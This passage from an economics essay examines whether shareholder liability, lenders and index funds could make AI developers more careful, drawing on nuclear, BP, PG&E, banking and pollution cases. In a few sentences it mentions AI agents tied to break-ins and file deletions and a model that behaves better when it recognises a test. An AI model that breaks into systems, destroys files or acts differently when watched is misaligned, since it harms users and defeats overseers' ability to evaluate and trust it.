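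Shareholders seem to have distinguished between more and less dangerous utilities. *A comparison of the effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents* found larger share-price losses at utilities that relied more on nuclear power, were already in trouble with the safety regulator, or had reactors near large cities. Investors could use the regulator's public record of violations to tell which utilities were more dangerous.

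American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the halt can't be credited to investors' reaction to it. Orders had collapsed after 1974, and the last one came in 1978. Koomey and Hultman (2011) calculated that about 40% of the reactors that utilities eventually cancelled had already been cancelled by 1979.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982, after spending about $10 billion on them. Utilities often gave several reasons for cancelling the same reactor.

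| Reason the utilities gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Weaker growth in demand for electricity | about half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, none for this reason alone |
| Cheaper ways to produce electricity | 18 |
| Refusal by a state | 6 |

Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil crises. Utilities normally kept 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but by the early 1980s they had well over 30%. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) likewise listed slower demand first among its five main reasons for the cancellations and delays, ahead of financing and regulation.

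Financing still mattered, because reactors took so long to build. Those ordered in the 1950s took about five years on average, while those ordered in the 1970s took about 14, and interest rates reached 20% around 1980. Most utilities' share prices had also fallen well below *book value*, the amount per share that the company had invested. A utility with 100 shares that had invested $30 a share and earned 10% on it would earn $3 a share. If it sold 50 more shares at $20 each to build a plant, its earnings would fall to $2.67 a share, even if the new plant also earned 10%. Managers who wanted to protect existing shareholders therefore had a good reason to stop building.

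This was partly indirect regulation, since state commissions set the prices that utilities could charge. The Energy Information Administration noted that a commission could make a plant affordable by allowing higher prices. Commissions also decided who paid when a utility abandoned a plant, and most often charged customers and taxpayers for most of the cost. Shareholders therefore lost less from bad investments than the headline figures suggest.

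Investors faced more of the risk as the industry changed. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies, which could not simply pass their losses on to customers. Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argued that this shift ended reactor construction. The collapse began four years before the law, so the shift can't explain it, but it may help explain why no revival followed. By 1984 OTA, which then advised Congress on technology, described nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

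Investors avoided nuclear plants mostly because they were expensive to build and their sales were uncertain. Fear of accidents contributed mainly by leading to new safety rules, which raised costs and caused delays. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982) put the cost of changes after the accident at around $50 million per plant.

The accident had a clearer effect on how utilities ran the reactors they already owned. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and compare them. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, described the utilities as hostages of each other, because another serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all. Economic pressure helped too, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown. Utilities later sold many reactors to independent companies that kept the profit from running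 them. The economist Catherine Hausman found no general decline in safety after these sales, and some measures improved.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. By late June, BP's shares had lost more than half their value, a loss of over $100 billion.

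The fall in BP's market value was larger than the final bill, which BP put at about $65 billion before tax by 2018, spread over many years. Some of the extra fall probably came from uncertainty, because nobody knew in June when the leak would stop. Kalra and colleagues suggest that uncertainty had a similar effect on Union Carbide. Investors also feared that BP would go bankrupt or be excluded from American waters, and the shares recovered part of their loss once BP had sealed the well.

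BP paid more than American law automatically required. A 1990 statute made oil companies pay for cleaning up a spill but capped most other damages at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP waived the cap. In June, after meeting President Barack Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for victims and suspended dividends for the rest of the year. A judge later found that BP had been grossly negligent. If a much smaller company had owned the well, the victims would have had far less money to collect.

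An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, and a corroded BP pipeline leaked oil in Alaska the following year. Investigators criticised cost-cutting and poor maintenance, but BP still made serious mistakes on the Gulf well. The company was profitable enough to pay for accidents the size of the two earlier ones without much effect on its value.

BP changed more after 2010. It replaced its chief executive, created a safety division with the power to stop work, and based staff bonuses for the last three months of the year entirely on safety. At the next annual meeting, about a quarter of shareholder votes opposed the director who chaired the board's safety committee. BP's own count of its most serious leaks and fires fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2015. But BP was also selling oil fields and refineries, including Texas City, to pay its bills, so some of the danger moved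 to other owners.

Investors probably influenced BP's choices, since a second spill might have put the company out of business. But BP also faced criminal charges, and the government temporarily barred it from new federal contracts. It is hard to say which of these pressures influenced BP most.

Evidence about BP's rivals is weaker. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell agreed in July 2010 to spend $1 billion on equipment for containing a deepwater leak. They had just seen BP lose half its value, but the government had also suspended deepwater drilling and soon required companies to show that they could stop a blowout. Every company in the Gulf worked under the new rules, so we can't tell how much of any later drop in accidents came from the rules and how much from fear among shareholders.

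### PG&E and California's fires

California makes it easier to collect damages from electric utilities than from most companies. Under a doctrine called *inverse condemnation*, a utility whose equipment starts a fire must pay for the property the fire destroys, even if the utility was not careless. The courts reason that power lines serve the public, so the public should share the cost. But the public shares it only if the state lets the utility raise its prices afterwards. In 2017 the state's regulator refused to let a San Diego utility recover $379 million from its customers for fires ten years earlier. Shareholders of other utilities could then see that they might have to pay for fires themselves.

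The following November, a worn hook broke on a transmission tower nearly a century old and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The line belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which was already facing claims over earlier fires.

| Date | PG&E share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | about $48 | The day before the fire |
| 15 November 2018 | about $18 | Growing evidence that PG&E's line was responsible |
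| 16 November 2018 | about $24 | The regulator's president had opposed letting PG&E go bankrupt |
| 14 January 2019 | about $8 | PG&E announced that it would file for bankruptcy |

The power lines were as dangerous on 16 November as they had been the day before, but the share price rose 37% because investors changed their estimate of who would pay. A promise of rescue can therefore raise a dangerous company's share price without making the company safer.

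PG&E was worth about $25 billion before the fire, but potential claims exceeded $30 billion. As in Shavell's model, its shareholders could not lose the full amount of the harm. PG&E settled with victims, insurers and local governments for $25.5 billion. Individual victims were to receive $13.5 billion, half of it in new PG&E shares, so compensation for people who had lost their homes depended partly on the company's share price. In the end, the trust that paid them covered only about 70% of their approved losses.

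PG&E's bankruptcy gave investors unusual influence. Hedge funds that had bought the company's shares and debt helped replace most of the board in April 2019, but state officials objected that the proposed directors included too many financiers and too few safety experts. The funds wanted a quick settlement that preserved the value of their holdings, and such a settlement did not necessarily require safer power lines.

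Courts and the state made more specific demands. PG&E was on criminal probation because one of its gas pipelines had exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. William Alsup, the judge supervising the probation, barred the company from paying dividends until it met its legal duties to clear trees near power lines. In July 2019 California created a fund of about $21 billion for future fire claims, funded equally by shareholders and customers. To get the fund's full protection, a utility needed a safety certificate, which required an approved fire-prevention plan and executive pay that depended partly on safety. The three largest utilities also had to spend $5 billion on fire prevention without earning their usual profit on it.

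PG&E's conduct changed, but slowly and at a cost to its customers. In October 2019 it cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses during dangerous winds. It would have had to pay for the damage if its equipment had started a fire, but it owed most customers nothing for food spoiled or business lost during a shutdown, so it had an incentive to shut off power too often. In 2021 another fire involving its equipment burned nearly a million acres. That summer PG&E began setting its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of a fault. It reported that fires on the lines with these settings fell by about two-thirds in 2022 from the 2018 to 2020 average.

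Shareholders lost money from the fires largely because of California's liability rule. But the threat of those losses had not led PG&E to replace the old hook in time, and regulators and the court mostly decided what the company had to do afterwards.

Other investors did learn from the case. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire destroyed thousands of buildings near Los Angeles, and suspicion fell on Southern California Edison's equipment. Shares in its parent company lost about a quarter of their value within a week, long before any court had decided the cause.

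### Four conditions

Investors' fear of losses had the most influence where several conditions held together:

1. Outsiders could measure the harm or the danger, and could link it to a particular company.
2. The law made that company's shareholders pay for a large part of the harm.
3. Smaller accidents happened often enough for investors, managers and regulators to learn from them.
4. The company survived the disaster and still had money to pay, so its owners had something left to protect.

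None of the cases fully met all four conditions. The Toxics Release Inventory regularly published figures for each factory, but most releases led to no payment. Bhopal had an obvious culprit, but the victims received too little compensation. BP met the second condition only after political pressure, and PG&E met the fourth only through a bankruptcy that did not fully compensate victims.

AI developers meet the first condition in part. Investigators have traced break-ins such as those of July 2026 to OpenAI's agents, much as they can trace a fire to a power line. But AI has no measure equivalent to pounds of chemicals released. Developers choose many of their own safety tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state is to publish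 only anonymous summaries. Investors could not use these to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, as they could compare chemical companies using the inventory.

The second condition is mostly missing for AI. No rule like inverse condemnation makes a developer pay whenever its model causes damage, and victims may struggle to prove that the damage would not have happened without the model. A legislature could change this for survivable catastrophes. The California case suggests that lawmakers would also have to decide in advance whether they would rescue a developer, because investors will otherwise set prices by guessing.

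AI's many small accidents may not be enough to meet the third condition. Power lines change little over decades, but developers replace their leading models within months, so the accident rate for last year's models may be a poor guide to the next one's. Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones. After a hundred cases of agents deleting files, a developer could learn to restrict file access without learning how to detect a model that hides its intentions. Even in industries with slower technology, companies often needed more than one disaster to become more careful. BP had the Texas City explosion before Deepwater Horizon, and PG&E had years of fires before the Camp Fire.

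The largest developers easily meet the fourth condition for accidents of the size these industries have had. A bill as large as BP's would equal about 4% of Anthropic's market value in early December 2026. The company could pay victims, but the loss may be too small to change its plans, as Texas City was for BP. A smaller developer could end up like PG&E, with claims larger than its value. No company could pay after a terminal catastrophe, and nobody could learn from it.

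It also helped when companies knew what to fix. Factories could install filters, and utilities could trim trees and replace old hooks. AI developers can restrict what their agents can access, but no one yet knows how to ensure that a highly capable model has safe aims. If investors feared a danger with no known remedy, they could demand less building, as happened with reactors. For AI, that would mean refusing to finance new data centres. But reactor orders dried up while electricity demand was lower than expected, whereas investors were still oversubscribing Anthropic's shares after reading a warning about extinction.

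## Do owners and lenders with more to lose take fewer risks?

Shavell's judgment-proof argument implies that limited liability makes owners careless. If so, owners who stand to lose more should run safer companies. American banks provide a test, because until the 1930s most bank shareholders could lose more than they had invested.

### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

Under *double liability*, if a failed bank's assets did not cover its debts, officials could charge its shareholders up to the face value of their shares. Someone who had paid $150 for a share with a face value of $100 could lose $250. As in Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, each shareholder was liable only for their own shares, but under double liability the charge was capped.

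Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, count 38 states that imposed double liability or something stricter on their banks in 1929. Federal law imposed double liability on national banks. Officials enforced it, recovering $68.4 million from national banks' shareholders between 1865 and 1934, or 28.3% of what creditors of the failed banks had lost. National bank directors, who approved the loans, were also exposed because each had to own at least $1,000 of the bank's stock at face value.

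This money arrived only after a bank had failed, so it could not keep the bank open. If banks with double liability failed less often, the most likely reasons are that their managers took fewer risks or that depositors trusted the banks more.

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared early twentieth-century banks under different liability rules. Where liability was stricter, bank shares fluctuated less and banks put less of their money into risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when owners with limited liability have most to gain from a gamble. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) reports that Esty's sample was 84 listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. With only three states, differences in their economies could explain some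 of the gap in risk-taking.

Grossman (2001) also concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking, but found that it did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. In his state-level data for 1892 to 1930, states with ordinary limited liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer during crises, especially in 1930. This weakens the case for using such a rule to protect against disasters.

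Aldunate and colleagues studied records of about 4,200 individual banks from the Great Depression. They compared banks of similar size in pairs of neighbouring states with different liability rules. Both states in a pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, because each district's Reserve Bank responded to the crisis differently. Banks with limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress, which includes closures, takeovers and emergency share sales. The result held when the researchers used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to adjust for local conditions. This comparison is stronger evidence than state totals, because small banks failed far more often in the Depression, so a state with many of them would have had more failures under any liability rule.

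Aldunate and colleagues found that before the crash, the limited-liability banks held no less cash than the other banks and had borrowed no more relative to their capital. Any extra risk probably lay in the quality of their loans or in what they did after their first losses, so comparing balance sheets in 1928 would not have revealed it.

Other studies link greater shareholder liability to more risk. In a sample of about 40 New York City banks, limited liability was associated with less volatile assets between 1929 and 1933. Bodenhorn found that switching to double liability raised banks' borrowing relative to their capital in the short term. This may be because depositors watch a bank less closely, and let it borrow more, when wealthy shareholders must help cover its losses.

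### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Changes to marriage laws in New England left some bankers with more to lose than others. Traditionally, a husband acquired most of his wife's money when they married, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the change.

Two bankers in the same town might each have $20,000 of their own and a wife with $30,000. If one married before the law changed, a ruinous failure could cost his household all $50,000. If the other married afterwards, his household could lose only his $20,000.

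*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, admitted losses later and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Age alone does not easily explain that pattern, although managers who married under the new laws were presumably younger, which might have made them bolder.

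This is probably the best evidence that personal exposure makes people careful, because the managers who could lose the money also decided which loans to make. An index fund that owns 1% of a developer has no comparable control.

### Why double liability ended

During the Depression, thousands of banks failed within a few years, and officials billed shareholders who were already in financial trouble. Many had bought their stock in the 1920s boom or inherited it, and had no influence over their bank's lending. Some people blamed the threat of further charges for low bank share prices, at a time when banks badly needed new investors.

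In June 1933, Congress removed double liability from new shares in national banks. It later allowed the banks to end it on existing shares from July 1937. Most states followed. Congress created federal deposit insurance in the same years and required new national banks to have more capital. In Mitchener and Richardson's account, these reforms moved responsibility for managing risk from bankers to regulators. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* gives a less political explanation, that double liability was part of a bargain between shareholders and creditors and disappeared when it no longer suited them.

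An AI catastrophe would create the same collection problem. Copying the old rule would also achieve almost nothing, because American companies now usually give their shares a face value of a fraction of a cent.

Suppose lawmakers instead set the charge equal to the shares' market value before the accident. Shareholders of the $1.5 trillion developer in the earlier examples could then lose $3 trillion. Halving a 1% yearly risk of doing $10 trillion of harm would be worth up to $15 billion a year to them, twice as much as before, so they would still refuse the $20 billion safety measure.

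### A ruling that protected parent companies

Unlike a bank's depositors, who choose where to put their money, people who live near a waste dump may never have dealt with its owner. Evidence on how liability affects harm to such outsiders comes from the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*.

A 1980 law requires companies to pay to clean up toxic sites they are responsible for, even after the sites have closed. Cleaning up a priority site costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. When a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Courts elsewhere used a narrower test. That year, the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests and ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the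 polluting site.

The ruling therefore changed the law much more in some regions than in others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared changes in pollution between the two groups of regions. For example, if releases had risen by 4% where the law changed and fallen by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ruling would be a rise of about seven percentage points. The study compared plants with the same parent company and plants using the same chemicals, so that a change at one company or in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

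In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection. These plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so the plants were making about as much as before but polluting more. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay for a clean-up. It was also concentrated in corporate groups whose executives' pay rose most with share-price volatility, as the value of stock options does.

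Share prices of the parent companies with the most to gain from the ruling rose by about 1%, after adjusting for the market, around the date of the oral arguments. Investors priced in the ruling's benefit, and in doing so rewarded companies for escaping the cost of harm.

An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but parents still had to obey pollution rules, and protection from a subsidiary's debts is worth little if the subsidiary can pay them. Clean-up bills often arrive decades after the pollution, and many plants never receive one, yet managers responded within five years to a change in who would pay. The study covers only a reduction in parents' liability, so it doesn't directly show whether increasing liability would make plants cleaner.

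A group such as SpaceX or Alphabet would have the same incentive if it moved a hazardous AI project into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Why lenders should dislike a gamble

Making owners liable for more is one way to encourage caution. Another is to rely on lenders, who share a company's losses but not its gains.

Suppose the $1.5 trillion developer choosing between a fast and a slow release owes $300 billion of that to lenders, so its shares are worth $1.2 trillion. As before, the slow release is certain to add $50 billion, while the fast one has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion and a 1% chance of ruining the company. The lenders gain nothing extra if the fast release succeeds and lose $300 billion if it ruins the company, so they prefer the slow one.

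The shareholders' expected gain from the fast release, in billions of dollars, is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,200 = 87

Debt raises shareholders' gain from the fast release by $3 billion, because lenders now bear part of the loss. Lenders who see the danger in advance will ask for about $3 billion in extra interest, which brings the gain back to $84 billion. Even perfectly accurate interest rates would therefore only remove the extra incentive that debt creates. Shareholders would still choose the fast release and ignore the $10 trillion of harm to outsiders.

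Lenders could stop the fast release only if the loan contract let them forbid it. They might not bother if the loan were secured on the developer's chips and buildings, because after an accident they would be repaid from that property before the victims received anything.

Economists have studied lenders' warnings most closely in banking, using *subordinated debt*. A failed bank repays this debt only after it has paid depositors and its other lenders, so the holders are the next to lose money after the shareholders. The *spread*, the extra yield they demand over safe government bonds, should rise with the chance of failure. If a one-year bond would be worthless after a failure, its yield should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra percentage point in the chance of failure. A high spread would make it expensive for a risky bank to grow, and regulators could treat it as a warning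 even if the bank's managers ignored it. But the spread becomes an unreliable signal once the shares are nearly worthless, because the subordinated lenders, like the shareholders, may then prefer that the bank gamble.

The economists Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu tested this idea in 1996 with American bank debt from 1983 to 1991. Early in the period, the government protected lenders to Continental Illinois, a large failing bank, and spreads had little relation to a bank's risk. By the end, regulators had become more willing to let lenders to failing banks lose money. Riskier banks then paid higher spreads, so lenders could evidently tell which banks were riskier when they expected to bear the losses.

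It is less clear whether managers responded to investors. In 2002, Flannery and Robert Bliss found no strong evidence that American banks changed course after investors marked down their shares or bonds. Some economists had wanted to require large banks to issue subordinated debt regularly. Congress asked the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to study the idea in 1999, but they did not recommend the requirement.

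### What lenders missed before 2008

Banks' lenders gave almost no warning of the financial crisis. A *credit default swap* insures a lender against a borrower's default, so its price shows how much lenders fear one. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, pointed out in his 2009 review of the crisis that the price for large financial companies' debt had fallen for years and was close to its lowest in the first half of 2007. Insuring $10 million of a big Wall Street bank's debt then cost roughly $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

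Lenders had made much the same mistake as the banks, believing that securities built from American mortgages were safe. They also had reason to expect the government to protect them. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had very little capital, but could borrow almost as cheaply as the government because lenders assumed it would rescue them. It did so in September 2008, and although the companies' shareholders lost nearly everything, their ordinary bondholders were paid in full.

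Lenders could not be sure of a rescue. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped another bank buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and Bear Stearns's lenders lost nothing. Six months later the government let a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail. An auction that October valued Lehman's bonds at less than nine cents on the dollar.

Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton later compared the bond spreads of American financial companies with measures of their risk over more than two decades. Riskier companies generally paid higher spreads, but this relationship was much weaker for the largest ones, which lenders most expected the government to save. Formal guarantees can have a similar effect. Goodspeed's *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* cites studies which found that badly designed or priced deposit insurance can encourage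 banks to take risks if regulation does not restrain them.

In the fast-release example, lenders who expected the government to repay them in four out of five disasters would ask for $0.6 billion of extra interest instead of $3 billion.

### Would a government rescue an AI developer?

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started a public argument in November 2025 when she suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for loans used to buy AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that at least five American companies were building leading models, and that if one failed, others would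 take its place.

Lenders had reasons to doubt this. In late October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. In an interview published the same week as Friar's remark, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, as it had been in financial crises. A tax credit isn't a rescue, and an insurer of last resort might pay victims without paying lenders. But a lender could reasonably conclude from the interview that Altman did not expect private companies to bear the whole cost of an AI disaster.

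Sacks's argument is convincing for a developer that fails because customers prefer its rivals. It is weaker if a single accident makes customers and lenders abandon all developers, or if the army depends on one company's models and can't quickly replace them. Governments have also promised not to rescue banks and then rescued them when the alternative looked worse.

The chance of a government rescue probably differs between developers. A lender to Anthropic could hardly count on the goodwill of an administration that had told federal agencies to stop using its products. And a government that needed Anthropic's models might keep them running but let the company's shareholders and lenders lose their money. Expecting that kind of rescue would not make either group less careful.

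Even government help only for victims can reduce the pressure on a developer, because the victims have less reason to sue. Simkovic argues that such help eventually leads governments to regulate the industry or make it buy insurance. Until then, he writes, limited liability gives investors something like free insurance.

### From banks and factories to AI developers

Banks fund most of their lending with other people's money. If shareholders have put in $10 of every $100 that a bank lends, a loss of just over 10% on its loans wipes them out, so the limit on what they can lose may affect ordinary lending decisions. Anthropic could pay for most accidents without its shareholders coming near that limit. Akey and Appel's finding about subsidiaries that were less able to pay suggests that the results apply best to small or heavily indebted developers. But no developer could pay for a disaster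 that costs $10 trillion, so for a disaster of that size they all resemble subsidiaries with few assets.

The evidence also comes from familiar dangers. Bankers had seen many loans go bad, and factory managers knew which chemicals were leaving the site. A founder who could lose a personal fortune would want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but might not know which precautions would prevent it. We can therefore learn little about a terminal catastrophe from either the banking or the factory studies.

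Borrowing would make developers more like banks. Amodei said in an interview quoted by The Korea Times that Anthropic hopes to be "investment grade" at some point, which means credit-rating agencies would consider it unlikely to default. A developer that wanted such a rating would have a reason to show the agencies that it could survive an accident. But more debt would move part of the loss from an accident from shareholders to lenders, which would give shareholders more reason to take risks.

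Owners close to ruin sometimes reduce risk instead of gambling. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz studied distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that on average the banks reduced their borrowing and their observable risks. Regulators may have restrained them, as may managers who feared losing their jobs. AI developers face much lighter supervision than banks, so they may behave differently.

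Anthropic's computing contracts already resemble debt in some respects. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google expect fixed payments for years and would lose money if Anthropic collapsed. Unlike ordinary lenders, they also gain when it grows, because they own part of it and sell it more computing capacity.

Lenders may worry more about whether AI will earn enough to cover the industry's debts than about an accident. A developer that owed $300 billion at 8.5% interest would have to pay about $3 billion in interest during a six-week safety delay, even though it couldn't yet sell the new model. If its lenders thought a missed payment was more likely than a catastrophe, they would have reason to want the model released on time.

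## Could investors who own the whole market demand more caution?

Most of the shareholders in the examples so far cared only about one company. But much of the stock market belongs to *diversified owners* such as index funds and pension funds, which hold shares in nearly every listed company. The three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold about 20% of the American stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. If an AI accident cut off the electricity for a month, the grocery chains, airlines and banks in their funds would lose money along with the developer.

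In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argued that investors who own the whole market should want each company to stop harming the others. A coal-burning utility may profit from its emissions, but an investor who also owns insurers and seaside hotels pays for part of the damage. Condon used this argument to explain why large investors had pressed fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions.

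Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory behind index funds. Holding shares in many companies doesn't protect an investor against *systematic risk*, which hits the whole market at once. Gordon therefore concluded that fund managers serve their clients by supporting shareholder campaigns that reduce this risk.

### How owning everything changes the sum

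In an earlier example, a fast release raised a developer's profits by 5% but added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction, which lowered the value of every company's shares by about 2%. The table applies this example to the $1.5 trillion developer, assuming that shares trade at 20 times yearly earnings and that all the world's listed shares are worth roughly $150 trillion.

| | The developer's shares | All listed shares |
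|---|---|---|
| Value before the release | $1.5 trillion | $150 trillion |
| Gain from higher profits | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Loss from the added risk | about $30 billion | about $3 trillion |
| Most added yearly risk that the gain would justify | 0.25 percentage points | 0.0025 percentage points |

An investor who owns only the developer's shares wants the release. An index fund that owns 1% of everything would gain about $0.4 billion on its stake in the developer and lose about $30 billion on its other holdings. The fund would tolerate only a hundredth as much added danger as the investor who owns only the developer.

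Diversified owners would also be less keen on a race. In the earlier two-company example, the first developer to cut its safety measures gained $475 billion in value while its rival lost $515 billion, so someone who owned both companies would lose $40 billion.

Owning the whole market also gives investors a reason to want caution when the catastrophe is survivable, which partly makes up for limited liability. The developer's shareholders refused to spend $20 billion a year to halve a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, because they could lose only $1.5 trillion. Suppose other listed companies would suffer 40% of the harm, or $4 trillion, and would collect 40% of the damages paid by the bankrupt developer, or $0.6 trillion. Someone who owned all the companies would lose $4.9 trillion in the accident. Halving the chance of it would save them an expected $24.5 billion a year, more than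 the $20 billion cost, so they would want the safety measure.

However, diversified owners also share in benefits that the developer can't charge for. If the fast release made workers at other companies more productive and raised profits everywhere by 3%, an index fund would gain despite the risk of extinction. Owning the whole market could therefore make an investor more impatient for AI than the developer's shareholders.

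### What a diversified owner still ignores

*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) describes the theory as one about *cross-firm externalities*, the costs that one company imposes on another. A patient's death after a hospital loses power may not affect any company's profits. If AI lowered wages and raised profits by the same amount, an index fund's returns would reflect only the higher profits.

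The omission is largest for extinction. At 20 times earnings, companies worth $150 trillion earn $7.5 trillion a year, so losing 2% of that costs their owners $150 billion a year. Divided by the release's 8 million expected deaths a year, that is about $19,000 per death prevented, while American regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million.

Most people with a pension would value their own lives at more than that. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, not just their wealth. A fund that followed this advice would ask its savers how much danger they would accept, and might become far more cautious than the sums above suggest.

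### Why fund managers might not act

The fund managers who cast the votes own little of the money they manage. Vanguard manages more than $10 trillion, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. If all of that were in shares and the average fee were 0.05% a year, a 2% fall in the market would cost Vanguard's clients $200 billion but Vanguard only $100 million a year in fees. A campaign with a 1% chance of stopping the release would therefore be worth about $1 million a year to Vanguard. Rival managers' clients would benefit just as much without paying for the campaign.

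A campaign aimed at a handful of AI developers might still cost little enough to be worthwhile. But the fund manager gains from it only if share prices reflect the danger. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2021), a summary by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists mispricing as one of four limits on what index funds can do about climate change. If investors ignore the risk of extinction, reducing it won't raise share prices or the manager's fees.

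The full article, *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023), adds that each manager runs dozens of funds whose interests conflict. With the numbers above, the fast release would benefit any fund that had more than 40% of its money in the developer. A manager that opposed the release to protect its general funds would hurt its AI fund, although it owes the investors in both a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to serve their interests. This conflict is probably less serious for extinction than for climate change, because no fund's investors would survive to enjoy the gain.

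Corporate law expects directors, including an AI developer's, to look after their own company, not their shareholders' other investments (Kahan and Rock 2023). *Fiduciary Deadlock* (Tallarita 2023) uses a hypothetical emissions cut at the oil company ExxonMobil to show how company managers' duties can conflict with those of fund managers. Some Exxon shareholders own nothing else, so a cut that helps an index fund may only cost them money.

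Gordon (2023) replied that courts already let directors accommodate a controlling shareholder. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, which the parent used to look for oil elsewhere while the subsidiary ran short of cash. The court allowed the dividends because every shareholder received the same amount per share. Gordon asked why directors who can run a company to suit its controlling owner could not also run it to suit diversified owners. The comparison isn't perfect, because the subsidiary's other shareholders received cash, while someone who owned only the developer would get nothing in return for a delay. The objection has less force at Anthropic, whose legal form already requires directors to consider people outside the company.

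Kahan and Rock also warn that competitors might undo the benefit. If one developer slows down and another takes its customers, diversified owners lose money on the first without making the world safer. They could ask every developer to slow down, but that carries a legal risk. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. A joint request to slow AI development might lead to a similar lawsuit.

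### How investors' climate campaigns faded

In 2021 the small hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the company. It argued that Exxon was unprepared for a shift away from oil. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed at least two of its candidates. The publisher illuminem cites this as an example of the kind of campaign Gordon thinks diversified investors might support.

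Engine No. 1's campaign at Exxon doesn't show that investors who own the whole market would sacrifice one company's profits for the sake of the others. Engine No. 1 also argued that Exxon had invested badly and earned too little for its own shareholders. With its new directors in place, Exxon bought Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

In a 2021 study of companies around the world, José Azar, Miguel Duro, Igor Kadach and Gaizka Ormazabal found that the three managers concentrated their private talks on large emitters in which they held big stakes. Companies in which the three owned more shares also tended to have lower emissions afterwards, especially in later years, when the managers had made public commitments on climate change. This fits the theory, but the managers may have owned more of the companies that were already going to cut emissions. A company can also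 lower its own emissions by selling a dirty power station to a private buyer, who may keep running it.

The three managers have since retreated. BlackRock opposed 98% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2025 and Vanguard supported none, according to The Daily Signal. The campaign group Follow This notes that BlackRock has also left an alliance of fund managers committed to net-zero emissions. Weil's *The Big Three & ESG* reports that all three scaled back what they expect from companies on sustainability or diversity for 2026. Not every manager retreated to the same extent, as the British manager Legal & General supported 42% of climate resolutions, according to Follow This.

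Political pressure was probably part of the reason. Insurance Journal (2026) mentions a backlash in the United States as well as disappointing results from earlier campaigns. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in the first half of 2024 to 9.7% in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall came from conservative groups' proposals, which attract very few votes.

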